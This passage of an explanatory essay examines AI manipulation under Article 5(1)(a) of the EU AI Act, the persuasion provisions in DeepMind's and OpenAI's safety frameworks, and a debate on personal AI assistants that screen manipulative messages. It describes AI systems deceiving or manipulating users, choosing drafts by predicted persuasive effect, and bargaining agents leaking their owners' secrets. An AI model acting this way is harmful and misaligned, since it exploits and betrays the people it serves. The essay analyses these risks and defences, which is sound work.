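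A company that uses AI to manipulate people may be breaking EU law even if it warns them. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The ban applies only if a system meets four conditions. It must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" someone's behaviour (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person makes a decision they otherwise would not have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

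The European Parliament widened the first two parts during negotiations over the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission had proposed to ban only subliminal techniques in systems intended to change behaviour. Parliament added manipulation and deception, and included systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the Commission's draft guidance as applying even if no human intended to deceive. The ban could therefore cover a company that trains a sales chatbot only to maximise revenue and never checks how it persuades customers. Spoofing law, by contrast, depends on the trader's intent.

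The harm threshold excludes many cases. Suppose a shop runs the chatbot from the ebook experiment and has it hide that it is promoting certain titles. The first three parts are arguably met, but buying an unwanted novel would hardly count as significant harm, particularly as the promoted books were no worse than the others. A chatbot that moved a pensioner's savings into a fund that benefited only the chatbot's owner would be a much stronger case of significant harm. Between these are systems that take a little from many people. The Act's preamble counts harms that build up over time, which would strengthen the case against a companion app that takes a few euros a day from its user. It is less clear how a regulator would treat a system that takes five euros, once, from each of a million customers.

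The third and fourth parts require evidence of what the person would otherwise have decided. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but hardly changed how many people switched sides on a policy. A regulator with a transcript full of appeals to guilt and false urgency could show that the company tried to manipulate someone, but not know whether it worked. The Act eases this problem by letting the regulator argue from the system's aim and from harm that was reasonably likely. A company might prefer not to know whether a tactic works, but it could find out by comparing people's decisions with and without the tactic, as researchers do.

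The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* are meant to help with such questions and include a section on manipulation. They are not binding, and the German regulator stresses that authorities must assess each case individually. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. Since August 2025, they have been able to seek fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

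The wording does not refer to speed. It covers a system that manipulates someone through monthly letters over two years, if the harm is serious enough, but not one that merely buys the dealer's shares before she can cancel. Whether it covers high throughput is less clear. A company that buried customers in true statements so that they would give up checking might be using a manipulative technique, but it could reply that it was only being thorough.

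### Limits that companies set themselves

The law applies once a system is on the market or in use. Some developers have also said they will watch for dangerous persuasive ability before release.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model needs extra precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. The company has tried to measure the first part of that definition in experiments with imaginary investments and invented supplements. These experiments provide much less evidence about the second part, since a participant could lose only about a dollar.

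OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models on persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. The highest grade was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category from the April 2025 version. It said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm and that the company would address it in other ways, including usage rules against political campaigning and investigations of covert influence operations.

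One of those criteria was that the harm must be either instantaneous or irreversible. A flash crash might come close to being instantaneous. Persuasion that spreads through a society over years, as Beth Barnes described it, would not be instantaneous. It might well be irreversible, but nobody could be sure of that until it was too late for a test before release. Still, OpenAI had a practical reason to rely on usage rules. A model that can persuade people to hand over their savings can also persuade them to give up a conspiracy theory, so the harm depends a good deal on who is using the model and for what.

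Both approaches address how persuasive a model is or what people do with it, not how fast it runs. DeepMind's definition depends on the scale of the harm, so the number of people a model can talk to at once matters. A model slightly more persuasive than a human salesman might qualify if it could talk to fifty million people, while a brilliant one that could talk to only ten might not. Either company can also change its own rules, as OpenAI did.

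### An adviser of one's own

A person could also have an AI read her messages before she does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued in an online discussion that this AI could defend her against an equally skilled attacker, because recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as producing one. If the attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to manipulate her most, a defender that is equally good at predicting people will expect the same effect.

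He also gave a more formal version. Suppose a woman's assistant wants to know how much she would value a heat pump if she had thought it through properly. It can't observe that, so it goes by how keen she sounds, which is 6 out of 10. A seller's AI then sends her a message that it expects to raise her keenness to 8, whatever the heat pump's merits. If the assistant knows everything the seller's AI knows, it expects the same rise, so it learns nothing new from an 8 and keeps its estimate unchanged. The seller can predict how the message will affect her, but not whether it will raise or lower the assistant's estimate.

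A listener's own AI assistant could help defend against manipulation, and part of the technology already exists. In the experiments with 19 models, software chose among drafts by predicting their effect, and the assistant could run the same kind of predictor on incoming messages. It could also check facts faster than any reader, since a model with web search graded more than 460,000 claims for the same study. Of the measures in this section, only such an assistant would directly offset an opponent's thinking speed, and it would also offset the opponent's throughput.

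But a message can score high because it manipulates or because it is right. A doctor's explanation of why a patient should finish her antibiotics ought to change the patient's mind. The assistant would have to judge whether the message gives good reasons, which can be much harder than predicting its effect.

Wei Dai, who took the other side in the discussion, described an attacker who imitates an ordinary conversation about ethics and patiently steers it towards a conclusion chosen in advance. If the conclusion is wrong, neither the person nor her assistant may be able to find the error, because nobody has a reliable method for settling such questions. The assistant might instead flag anything her friend would not normally say. Dai feared that people would then avoid telling each other when they had honestly changed their minds, in case the filters flagged them as victims of an attack. The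 filters would then partly determine what a society came to believe.

Christiano replied that the assistant should look at what a message does rather than guess whether the sender is malicious. He conceded that his argument had a gap, because the attacker has seen all its drafts while the defender sees only the one that was sent, so a single slanted message might be chance. He thought a pattern would expose the attacker. If honest messages were equally likely to lean either way, ten in a row would lean towards the attacker's conclusion by luck only about one time in a thousand. This test works against someone who claims to be neutral, but less well against an open advocate, whose messages all lean one way anyway, or in a discussion where the good arguments really are on one side.

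He expected filtering to be a minor part of the defence. An assistant could also track who had misled people before and avoid them, or gather evidence for a legal claim. He limited his argument to people going about their ordinary business, where the problem is usually a false statement, a misleading hint or a threat. He agreed that in the long moral conversation that worried Dai, people might have to rely on others they could not fully trust.

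Equal skill is also a hard condition to meet. Owners of the weaker bargaining agents in *Project Deal* got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair, so someone with a weaker assistant may not find out that it is missing things. The assistant must also be loyal, and some bargaining agents gave their owner's secrets to the other side when asked. Finally, the seller may know something that the assistant cannot work out by reasoning. If a letting agent says that two other people are coming to see the flat at six, a clever assistant can point out that letting agents often say this, but someone would have to be there at six to find out whether it is true.
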